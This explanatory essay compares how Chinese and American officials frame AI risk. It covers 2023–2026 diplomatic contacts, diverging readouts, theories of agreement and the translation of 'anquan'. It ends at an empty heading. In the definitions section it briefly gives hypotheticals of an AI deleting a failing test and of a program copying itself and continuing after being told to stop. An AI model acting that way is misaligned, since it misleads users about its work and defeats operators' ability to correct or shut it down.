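# How AI risk arguments are translated between China, the United States and other powers, and which framings have led to agreement

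## Who argues about AI risk between the great powers, and what has to be translated

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a subject of diplomacy between China and the United States in November 2023, when both governments signed a declaration at Bletchley Park, England, on the risks of the most advanced AI systems. Their officials and presidents have since discussed the subject in Geneva, Lima, Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. Companies in these two countries build the most powerful models, so an agreement that left out either country would miss much of the danger. The two countries are also rivals in trade, military power and AI.

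Officials, scientists and company heads in China and the United States may have the same danger in mind but describe it differently, as a threat to national security, to human control or to development. Such a choice of words, examples and values is a framing, and changing it for a new audience takes more than translating the words. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slowdown for safety reasons. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that he also warned in the essay of grave danger to the world if China took the lead. An official in Beijing might accept the case for caution but can hardly accept the warning about China, so anyone making Amodei's case there has to find other reasons for it.

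### The dangers under discussion

Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or the breakdown of a society, through misuse, accident or loss of control. One example is a small group using a model to design and spread a pandemic virus. Chinese, American and other specialists wrote in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) that a major AI-assisted biological attack may be possible "within months or years".

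A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Lim and Kok give Anthropic's Mythos and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as examples, and place China slightly behind the United States in frontier AI.

Alignment, in Chinese *duiqi* (对齐), means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. A programming assistant that deletes a failing test when its user wanted the fault repaired is misaligned in a small way. Specialists do not agree on one definition. The Singapore text emphasises a system's behaviour, and a note in its glossary says that other authors use definitions that are not equivalent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of the Bletchley summit, refers to human "intentions, values, or norms". It says these may be the developer's, the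 user's, a community's or those of society as a whole. This leaves open whose values an AI system should follow, which is a large question between governments with different political values.

Loss of control (*shikong*, 失控) means that people can no longer correct, limit or stop an AI system. An example would be a program that copied itself to computers its operators could not reach and kept running after they ordered it to stop. Bengio and colleagues define a "loss of control scenario" more strictly, as one in which a system operates outside anyone's control and there is no clear path to regaining it.

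### Three kinds of forum

In official talks, which diplomats call Track I, participants speak for their governments and, within their instructions, can commit the state to a further meeting, a telephone line or a jointly agreed sentence. So far, China and the United States have made only political agreements on AI, which no legislature has ratified and no court can enforce. These agreements last as long as the leaders want them to. After official talks, each government usually publishes its own summary, called a readout, and the two often differ.

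In a Track 1.5 meeting, serving officials attend in a private capacity and meet scholars, former officials and sometimes company staff. The officials can try out ideas, learn the other side's limits and report back to their governments, but they can make commitments only in official talks.

A Track II dialogue is an unofficial meeting of experts and former officials from rival states. The participants can commit only themselves, for instance to a joint statement, shared research or a recommendation that each will take to contacts in government. Because they cannot bind their countries, they can discuss their countries' weaknesses more freely than diplomats can.

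Actual meetings do not always fit these types. The Singapore text came out of a scientific exchange on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. Casper and Mindermann (2026), who were among its lead writers, list contributors from Alibaba, Huawei, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They also list staff of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (a research institute under the industry ministry), Britain's AI Security Institute, the European Union's AI Office and an Indian ministry. All contributed as individuals. With so many public employees taking part, the exchange looked much like Track 1.5, although its subject was technical research and its organisers had not set it up as a dialogue between two rivals. The text is good evidence of what specialists in China and the United States can jointly endorse, but weak evidence of what either government thinks.

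### Who speaks for China

Authority in China comes from the top of the Communist Party. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary and the country's president, sets the direction in his speeches, and lower officials study them for phrases to repeat and tasks to carry out. The speeches contain few details. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi called for communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and to keep AI always under human control. With statements like this, Xi gives ministries and scholars permission to work on the subject and leaves them to decide how.

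Party decisions rank next. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for an AI safety oversight system in a long decision on economic and political reform that sets tasks up to 2029. The State Council (China's cabinet), ministries and regulators turn such calls into plans and rules, and some of the rules bind companies. For example, measures that the internet regulator and six other bodies issued in 2023 make companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public responsible for the content their systems produce.

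Standards bodies supply the technical detail. The main one for AI safety is TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. Much of what it publishes is voluntary, but companies read it with some care because regulators can build on it later.

Scholars with advisory roles have the lowest formal rank and are the hardest to weigh. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, whom the science ministry appointed in 2019 to head an expert committee on AI governance, also sat on the steering committee of the Singapore exchange. When a scholar in that position makes an argument abroad, foreign listeners often cannot tell whether he is passing on official thinking, trying to change it, or speaking only for himself. After Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Fudan University (2026) carried an article that called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising, but this is an academic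 forecast that no ministry has to act on.

### Who speaks for the United States

A foreign government that receives an American promise on AI has reason to ask which branches of government support it, because the constitution divides authority among branches that can overrule one another. The president conducts foreign policy and directs the departments by executive order, but a successor can cancel the order. Trump revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI safety on the day he returned to office in January 2025. Only Congress can pass a statute, and two thirds of the senators voting must consent to a treaty. Federal courts can set aside a department's rule if it goes beyond what the statute allows.

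Departments write rules and negotiate, each in its own field. In 2026 the Treasury has been the most visible US department in the AI talks with China. On 20 September Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, met the vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. According to Lim and Kok, Bessent told journalists afterwards that an AI dialogue now existed. He Lifeng runs economic policy in Beijing, so AI has been discussed alongside tariffs and farm goods, by officials who mainly handle trade.

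AI companies have no public authority, but they own the frontier models, run most of the tests and would usually be the first to know of an accident. In September the two governments agreed on an incident channel, a direct line for warnings of serious AI incidents. The plan for it doesn't include companies, and Lim and Kok count this among the plan's gaps. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told them that companies on both sides would keep pressing for an advantage whatever the governments set up.

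### Weighing a text by its author

A text has weight if its author can bind someone, and a diplomatic text has more if the other side publishes the same words. Both sides published results from Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an "AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, along with a channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), has nearly the same clause with "Super Intelligence (SI)" in place of AI. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official name for all AI and does not imply superhuman ability. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake.

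The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the new name. The Chinese list has no such item, and Chinese officials went on writing "AI". The two governments evidently settled the clause on the dialogue and the channel together, but only the White House reported an agreement on the name.

Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting call for the same caution. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Xinhua's readout of the meeting includes Xi's general sentence about human control but nothing about armed forces. Bessent's account carries considerable weight because he is a cabinet secretary who travelled to the meeting, but it is still an American account given in a television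 interview, and it carries less weight than a sentence that appears in both readouts.

### The values each side appeals to

These differences go beyond vocabulary. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu compared the two governments' accounts of the May summit and found that Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine. Both said the summit had produced stability, but they meant different things by the word.

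Chinese official discourse appeals most often to stability, development, sovereignty and collective security. Stability covers order at home and predictable relations abroad. Development includes poorer countries' claim to a share in new technology, and sovereignty is each state's right to make its own rules. Collective security treats safety as shared by a society or a group of states. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry used this language about a meeting of G20 trade ministers, saying it had defended the common interests of China and other developing countries, according to Xinhua's *China upholds principles, promotes dialogue at G20 trade ministers' meeting* (2026).

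American official discourse appeals to liberty, innovation, leadership and national security. Liberty here means free speech and freedom from state direction, for companies as well as citizens. Leadership means staying ahead of other countries, which officials often treat as necessary for the other three. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Both governments care about all eight values to some degree, but the lists are a guide to which appeals work at home.

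Both countries are also divided internally. Less than two months after Trump's remark about guardrails, Bessent said he expected to exchange methods with China for testing advanced models before their release. AsiaOne reports that he has also had to play down differences with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, over which AI chips China may buy. Disagreements are less often public in China, so they are easier to miss. Alibaba publishes capable models that anyone can download, yet one of its employees contributed to the Singapore text, in which Casper and Mindermann connect powerful downloadable models with many cases of misuse. The Chinese government has to reconcile its declarations that it takes AI safety seriously with its objections to measures that could keep it from catching up.

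### Other powers

The European Union acts mainly through law. Its AI Act of 2024, which it justifies on grounds of health, safety and fundamental rights, binds companies that sell in the EU, wherever they are based. Britain called the Bletchley summit and funds the AI Security Institute, a state body that tests frontier models. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised "security, opportunity and growth" in a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues. In another foreword to that report, India's minister Ashwini Vaishnaw tied AI safety to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data. Russia stresses technological sovereignty and has not taken part in most of these contacts. The report's printed list of states that nominated experts to advise on it includes China but not Russia or the United States.

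### The main contacts since 2023

Trump and Xi's next meeting is due within days. Trump said Xi would come to the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026), published on 5 December. The summit themes listed in Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) include "super intelligence" and digital innovation, but there is less reason to expect a joint text on AI from the G20 as a whole. In July, sources told Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, that Washington had cut back the agenda. When the trade ministers met in Milwaukee in the autumn, they agreed on a joint statement only on food. Any news on AI is more likely to come from Trump and Xi, who also have tariff cuts and a trade truce to settle.

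- 1–2 November 2023, Bletchley Park: 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the EU sign a declaration on frontier AI risks.
- 14 May 2024, Geneva: American and Chinese officials hold their governments' first talks devoted to AI.
- 16 November 2024, Lima: Biden and Xi affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- 13–15 May 2026, Beijing: Trump and Xi discuss an official AI dialogue but do not formalise it.
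- 23–25 September 2026, Washington: Trump and Xi establish the dialogue and agree to set up the incident channel.
- 19 November 2026, Shenzhen: Trump and Xi meet again, with human control of AI among their subjects.
- 14–15 December 2026, Miami (planned): Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in the year, at the G20 summit.

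## What counts as convergence, and how rivals can agree without sharing reasons

After Trump and Xi meet in Miami, each government will probably publish its own account again, and readers will have to judge how close the two have come on AI. Convergence means that governments describe or handle a danger more similarly than they used to. It ranges from sharing a phrase to a company delaying a model because of a warning from the other country.

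### Five levels of convergence

| Level | What it means | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | Officials on both sides use the same term for a danger or a goal | Official texts from both sides in the original languages, with the term applied to similar cases |
| Parallel commitments | Each side, on its own account, promises or requires similar conduct | Laws, orders, standards or pledges that contain similar duties |
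| Matching or joint text | Both governments publish the same commitment, in one document or in two | The sentences side by side, together with anything that only one side published |
| Working mechanism | Named people meet or exchange information under the agreement | A second meeting, a tested telephone line, a document handed over |
| Changed behaviour | A government or company does what it would not otherwise have done | A dated decision that cost something, and grounds for thinking the agreement caused it |

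Governments need not reach the levels in order. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea, which forbade their warships to aim guns at each other in mock attacks. Their navies then met regularly to review complaints. The agreement gave the two governments a working mechanism and, by most accounts, changed their navies' behaviour, though the governments shared few political ideas.

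Parallel commitments are easy to overlook because no ceremony marks them. In July 2023, leading American AI companies promised the White House that they would test models for dangers before release. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed safety pledges that also covered testing. The two groups made no promises to each other, so neither could accuse the other of a breach.

Changed behaviour is the hardest level to prove, because it requires a guess about what would have happened without the agreement. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. They argued that states often keep their treaties because the treaties require very little of them. By this measure, a promise to hold a meeting that both sides already wanted is shallow,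 even if both keep it.

The scale also helps in assessing general statements about convergence. Before the September summit, Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, wrote in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* ("China and the US should jointly advance AI safety," 2026) that the two countries were starting to converge on the importance of AI safety. As evidence, Xiao cited recent public remarks about preparing for artificial general intelligence by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Zhipu. These remarks are shared words from heads of companies and laboratories. They make it easier for officials to use the same language but do not commit them to it.

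### Politeness, ambiguity and coincidence

A sentence in a diplomatic statement counts as evidence of convergence only if officials might plausibly have left it out. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) described the Geneva talks of May 2024 as "in-depth, professional and constructive", but that is a stock phrase officials could have used for almost any meeting that did not go badly.

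Ambiguity is harder to detect, since both sides may have wanted it. Suppose a criminal gang downloads a Chinese model and uses it to shut down hospitals in Ohio. If officials had settled the meaning of "incident", they could say whether this is an AI incident under the September agreement and whether Beijing owes Washington a warning. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

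Two governments can also act alike because their interests happen to coincide, with no understanding between them. In September, before the summit, both rejected calls to restrain AI development. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China, while the Chinese leadership and state-backed media treated Amodei's warnings as scaremongering meant to help the United States. Their positions matched, though each rested on suspicion of the other. Under an agreement, each side also knows what the other has undertaken to do and can object if it stops. Coinciding interests are still a useful starting point, because neither side has to be persuaded to change its position.

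### Three accounts of agreement between people who differ

The American philosopher John Rawls argued in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987) and *Political Liberalism* (1993) that a free society can hold together even when its citizens disagree about religion and morality, because they can all endorse the same basic political principles, each for reasons drawn from their own outlook. A believer may support freedom of conscience because forced faith is worthless to God, and a follower of John Stuart Mill may support it because people should choose their own way of life. Neither has to accept the other's reason, and both regard the principle as morally right.

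Rawls contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that the parties keep because they would currently lose too much by breaking it. His usual example was a treaty between two states with opposed interests. Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe were in a similar position. Both thought a ruler should enforce the true religion, and they accepted toleration only while neither side could win. Rawls's test was whether a party would still support the arrangement if that party became dominant.

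This is a demanding test for AI agreements. An agreement passes only if Washington would still want an incident channel with American models five years ahead, and Beijing would with Chinese models ahead by as much. A government that would drop the channel once it had such a lead has only joined a truce. Rawls was also writing about citizens who share a constitution and accept one another as equals, and he made a separate argument about relations between peoples in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). Applying overlapping consensus to China and the United States is therefore a generous analogy.

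Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, proposed a less demanding standard for agreement. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he observed that judges who disagree about the foundations of law still decide cases together. They agree on a result, and perhaps a modest principle behind it, without settling the larger theory. People can agree to protect an endangered species although one of them thinks humans have duties to nature, another worries about ecosystems and a third hopes for new medicines. Sunstein thought leaving the theory unsettled had advantages, because nobody has to give up a deep conviction, the losers in one case are not told that their whole outlook is wrong, and the law can change as people learn. He also acknowledged that people can agree on a result and be mistaken.

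Sunstein distinguished such agreements from those in which people accept an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires. Nearly all Americans support free speech, for example, but they disagree about what it covers. Much of the official language on AI is similar. Governments that favour "human control" may disagree about which systems need it and how much is enough. An incident channel is a better candidate for what Sunstein had in mind, because it is a practice that two governments could run for different reasons. But his mechanism depends on the parties knowing the concrete result they are agreeing to, and they know only part of it until they define an incident.

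Rawls and Sunstein explain how people with settled views can agree. The international relations scholar Amitav Acharya studied how an idea from abroad becomes acceptable. In *How Ideas Spread: Whose Norms Matter?* (2004) he called this process localization. Respected local figures take up a foreign norm, present it in familiar terms, attach it to existing beliefs ("grafting") and remove the parts that clash with those beliefs ("pruning").

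His cases came from ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states. In the early 1990s, scholars there adapted the European idea of common security, which holds that states are safer when they seek security together with their adversaries. They dropped its more formal mechanisms to suit ASEAN's habits of informal consultation and consensus. The adapted idea helped lead to the ASEAN Regional Forum in 1994. Proposals to let members comment on or intervene in one another's internal affairs failed because they conflicted with the rule of non-interference, which governments valued highly.

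Xi's remarks at the White House on 24 September can be read as localization in Acharya's sense. According to Sputnik's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026), he called for people to keep control of AI and, in the same sentence, for a "people-centred" approach (*yi ren wei ben*, 以人为本), a phrase the Party has used about its own policies since the 2000s. A Chinese official can repeat that sentence without seeming to adopt a foreign idea. But Chinese officials may have arrived at the idea themselves. To show that this was localization, a historian would need to trace who brought the idea in from abroad and what they changed.

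### The same ideas applied to AI

Five researchers, most of them based in Cambridge and Beijing, argued in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone, Liu and colleagues, 2020) that mistrust between regions comes more from misunderstanding than from fundamental disagreement. They gave the example of China's social credit system, which Western commentators often described as a single score for every citizen when it was a patchwork of schemes. They also argued that real disagreement need not prevent cooperation, because countries do not need common standards for every use of AI and can sometimes agree on a practical matter while disagreeing about the values behind it. They recommended translating more documents, holding conferences in different regions and working out where global agreement is needed and where countries can safely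 differ.

The point about practical matters has held up better than the one about misunderstanding. Since 2022 Washington has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and both governments understand well enough why. Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that neither country should have illusions about their differences. But rivals who understand each other's aims can still mistake an accident for an attack. Bessent also gave preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems" as one purpose of the new dialogue, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

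Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap: The Case for an 'Incompletely Theorized Agreement' on AI Policy*, applied Sunstein's idea to a different dispute, between researchers who concentrated on present harms such as discrimination and those who concentrated on the long-term dangers of much more capable systems. Stix and Maas proposed that the two communities work together on selected policies that both had reason to want, while keeping their separate outlooks.

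This comparison only partly applies to China and the United States. Researchers who disagree over priorities do not normally suspect each other of planning to use shared work as a weapon, and they mostly live under laws that protect them all. Governments have to consider what the other side could do with whatever it learns, so an agreement between them may leave out each side's reasons but has to be much more careful about what information they share.

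### Are such agreements too cheap to last?

The usual objection is that a government loses nothing by signing a text that requires little and explains nothing. Its signature therefore reveals little about its intentions, and when relations worsen, it has no shared conviction that would give it a reason to keep its commitments. Recent events support much of this objection. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) announced an intergovernmental channel, and officials first met six months later in Geneva. Xiao notes that no formal dialogue followed in the next two years, although the technology was advancing fast and accidents were multiplying. In July 2024 China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control over an unrelated dispute about American arms sales to Taiwan.

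*A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, a commentary published by the Washington research institute Brookings, warned that without common objectives the dialogue would become "another forum for ritual airing of grievances". It suggested concentrating on several concrete problems that could be solved.

Sunstein's defenders can reply that shared reasons do not guarantee that an agreement will last. States with the same ideology have fallen out badly, as China and the Soviet Union did in the 1960s. A government that supports a practice for its own reasons still has those reasons when it stops trusting its partner. The US and Soviet navies each wanted to avoid collisions whether or not they believed the other's promises, and their 1972 agreement outlasted the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. A government can also come under pressure from language it accepted for other reasons. In the Helsinki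 Final Act of 1975, the Soviet Union accepted language on human rights largely in return for recognition of Europe's borders. Dissidents then quoted that language against their own governments for years.

The reply works best for practices that serve each side even when relations are bad, and that officials carry out often enough to notice when they stop. A dialogue held when the leaders are on good terms has neither advantage. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough after the September summit but thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. That will depend on whether the groups survive the next quarrel, perhaps over Taiwan. Xi asked for closer coordination on AI and warned Trump about Taiwan in the same remarks in Shenzhen.

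### The two texts of September 2026

The White House issued its fact sheet on Xi's visit late on Friday 25 September. Xinhua published China's list of results in Chinese as *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), and an official English version appeared on Saturday. The table takes the American wording from The Korea Times's quotations of the fact sheet.

| Element | White House, in The Korea Times | Xinhua, English | Xinhua, Chinese |
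|---|---|---|---|
| Status | "The two countries established" | "The two sides agree on the establishment of" | 双方同意建立 ("the two sides agree to establish") |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | 中美人工智能对话 ("China-US AI dialogue") |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" | 交流人工智能相关风险和惠益 (the same, for AI) |
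| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | 今年11月 ("this November") |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" | 人工智能事件的沟通渠道 ("a communication channel for AI incidents") |
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | No such item | No such item |

The two governments' accounts give the same purpose and channel, in almost the same words in English. Each puts its own country first in the name, as is customary in diplomacy. The American account describes the dialogue as already existing and the Chinese account describes it as agreed, but both refer to a "next" session, so both governments seem to count an earlier exchange as the start. Unlike "in November", "by November" would allow an earlier meeting.

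The close match in English is weaker evidence of joint drafting than it looks. Xinhua's earlier English summary, *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), had "the next round to be held in November". About three hours later, the official English version used the American phrase, "the next exchange will occur". By then the White House text had been public for hours, so a translator in Beijing may have borrowed from it. The Chinese-language list is better evidence. It has the dialogue, the purpose, the next session and the channel in the same order, which would be odd unless officials had settled the content beforehand.

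There was no such match on the name. Reporters asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about it on the Saturday, and a spokesperson replied that China attached importance to the American position and respected the American choice of term. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that the parties could talk further "to seek consensus", which implies they had not yet agreed. In the Chinese version of the answer, carried in HKCNA's *中國外交部：尊重美方“超級智能”提法* (2026), the spokesperson likewise used "artificial intelligence" for the subject and treated "super intelligence" as an American expression. The answer conceded nothing but avoided a flat denial, which would have embarrassed Trump the day after a state visit.

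Two days later, Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, still reported as fact that both leaders had agreed on the name. Anyone relying on such coverage would have counted it as a shared term, even though one of the two governments was not using it.

Later Chinese readouts settle the matter fairly well. In the September account of the White House talks, Trump speaks of *rengong zhineng* (人工智能), artificial intelligence. In the Shenzhen account two months later (Yicai, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, 2026), Trump proposes cooperation on *chaoji zhineng* (超级智能), super intelligence, while Xi, a few lines earlier, still says *rengong zhineng*. Chinese editors had begun to use Trump's own term when reporting his remarks, but not when reporting Xi's. They did this as a courtesy, and Acharya would probably add that the American term had no Chinese sponsor with a reason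 to adopt it.

On the five-level scale, the dialogue and the channel therefore reach the level of matching text, while the name does not even reach shared words. A working mechanism would require a session with named participants or a line that officials have tested. Yicai's text of the Shenzhen readout mentions neither, although both governments had given November as the date. Bessent had said beforehand that the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue. Officials may have met without publicity, but the scale is based on evidence, so an unreported meeting does not count.

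Readers also can't tell from the sentences what each government wants from the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. China has long called for global governance of AI, so the two governments have agreed to meet but hope for different results. Sunstein's account allows for that. The agreement would come under strain if Chinese officials proposed common rules and the Americans took this as a breach of the understanding. The published clause would not settle who was right, because "exchange views" fits both readings.

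### What the American order on the name changed

On 29 September, four days after the fact sheet, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. The order directs federal departments to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy papers, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The order does not change the wording of existing statutes, regulations or contracts. It gives SI the current legal definition of AI, which is a machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments.

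For now, an "SI incident" in the American text covers the same systems as an "AI incident" would. But the order gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new statutory definition, which Congress would still have to pass, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). If the new definition were narrower or wider than the old one, the matching clauses on the dialogue and the channel would begin to cover different things, even if their wording stayed the same.

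Outside the administration, "superintelligence" already has another meaning. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) notes that AI developers usually use the word for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Beijing therefore had a practical reason, apart from pride, to keep the older term, since a Chinese lawyer given a text on "SI incidents" could reasonably ask whether it left out accidents with ordinary systems.

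American usage also varies. The order set no date for the change, and Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) found that the White House's own website still had the slogan "Lead the World in AI" three days after the signing. Giella reported in early December that some federal agencies were still writing "AI". While defending the name that week, Trump said of the technology that "sometimes it might be too super."

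### Comparing many documents at once

A single pair of sentences can be unrepresentative, so some researchers have compared whole collections of documents. In *Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim, Loke and colleagues (2025) examined more than 40 policy and corporate governance documents from China and the United States in their original languages. They adapted the categories of AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, and coded each document for the risks it named and the governance methods it favoured. They then rated how much the two countries' documents overlapped.

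They found strong or moderate overlap on several topics, including algorithmic transparency, system reliability and the involvement of many groups in governance. Negotiators could raise these subjects without first persuading the other side that they matter. On the scale, this overlap is evidence of shared words and some parallel commitments. The collection mixes government and company documents, which bind different people, and the presence of a concern in both countries doesn't show how much either would give up for it. Transparency might mean that a user learns why a bank refused a loan, or that a regulator can inspect the bank's system.

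Chinese scholars have picked out other subjects. When Biden and Xi agreed on AI talks in 2023, researchers at Tsinghua wrote an essay about what the talks might cover. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, later translated it as *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*. The researchers saw some consensus on basic principles for military AI but expected more from discussing AI's effects on society and its use against crime and terrorism. Their ranking depends on political judgement as well as on how much the two sides agree, because a topic on which both have similar principles may still be too sensitive to discuss.

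Overlap also doesn't show whether cooperation would be safe. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui, Thurnherr and colleagues, 2025) considers whether joint work in a given area would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. It identifies two suitable areas, verification (ways to check that another party is keeping its promises about AI) and shared protocols (such as agreed procedures for handling a risk). Both could help put an agreed text into practice. These conclusions are specialists' reasoned judgment, and no government has to accept their estimate of the dangers.

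Surveys show that people in China view AI much more favourably than people in the United States. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, reproduced in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83 per cent of respondents in China thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, against 39 per cent in the United States. In the 2025 *Edelman Trust Barometer*, 72 per cent of respondents in China trusted AI, against 32 per cent in the United States. Both polls ran online, and Chinese respondents to such polls tend to be more urban and better educated than the population. Some may also hesitate to criticise a technology that the state promotes.

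Neither question was about catastrophic risk. A person can like a translation app and still want strict controls on models that could help someone make a virus. The figures are more relevant to how leaders can present an agreement at home. An American official can appeal to worries that many voters already have, while a Chinese official addresses a public that mostly expects to benefit from AI, and so has more reason to describe safety as a condition of progress.

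## Safety and security: two English words, one Chinese word

A Chinese official who describes AI safety as a condition of progress uses the word *anquan* (安全), which also means security. In *Not All anquan Is the Same* (2026), Xingyu Zhao, a computer scientist at Wuhan University, distinguishes the two by the direction of harm. Safety concerns harm that a system does to its surroundings, and security concerns harm that outside threats do to the system. A self-driving car that misjudges a lorry in fog has a safety problem, and one whose software a hacker has altered has a security problem.

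English speakers also blur the distinction. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) complains that people sometimes use the two terms interchangeably. But *anquan* also has a wide political range. It appears in the Chinese terms for food safety, cybersecurity, national security and "political security", which in practice means the Communist Party's hold on power. The word before *anquan* usually makes the meaning clear, but "AI *anquan*" (人工智能安全) is ambiguous. It can refer to a model that does not harm people, a model that hackers cannot corrupt, or a model that produces nothing the Party forbids.

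### How a translator's choice changes a promise

Official translators mostly follow the customary English for each compound. One passage of the Party's July 2024 decision lists several dangers to the public. The translators used "safety" for food and drugs, "cybersecurity" for networks, and "biosafety and biosecurity" for a single Chinese term. There was no established English for the AI compound, and they chose "safety". The table gives the AI clause and two other common sentences, each with the alternative translation an English reader might have seen.

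| Chinese | Usual English | With the other word |
|---|---|---|
| 建立人工智能安全监管制度 | "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" | Establish a system for regulating AI security |
| 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控 | Ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable | Ensure that AI is secure, reliable and controllable |
| 不发展是最大的不安全 | "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security" | Failing to develop is the greatest threat to safety |

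If the word is translated as "safety", the clause is a promise to stop AI from hurting people, but if it is translated as "security", the clause could be about hackers or subversion. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, argued for "safety" because the clause appears alongside disasters and public health threats, while the decision deals with AI-generated content elsewhere. He also thought "supervision and regulation" was closer to the Chinese than "oversight", so the official English may make the commitment sound milder than it is.

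The second sentence can mislead in the opposite direction, because an American who reads "safe, reliable and controllable" may think China's leaders have promised to keep AI under human control. Party leaders used the phrase for years, and Sheehan concluded from the context that they mainly meant national security and China's own control over the technology.

The third is a Party saying that Chinese advisers often quote in discussions of AI. In English it is an ordinary argument about national weakness, but the Chinese version uses the same word as calls for AI safety. An official can therefore answer a proposal to slow down by saying that slowing down is itself unsafe.

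The names of institutions also change in translation. In February 2025, scholars and institutes in China launched a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Its Chinese name means "China AI development and *anquan* research network", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), but its English name is the "China AI Safety and Development Association". The English name reverses the Chinese order, which puts development first, as the Party usually does when it pairs the two terms. The English version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* uses "safety" in its title and "security" in its first principle.

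American translators added to the confusion by using "security" where an English reader would expect "safety", and "safety" where the reader would expect "security". In 2019 Stanford University's DigiChina project published part of a Chinese think tank's report as an "AI Security White Paper", although the report's discussion of AI *anquan* starts from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and Stephen Hawking's worries (DigiChina, 2019). Four years later, another American team translated a Chinese standard that dealt largely with forbidden content as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

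### The holistic view of national security

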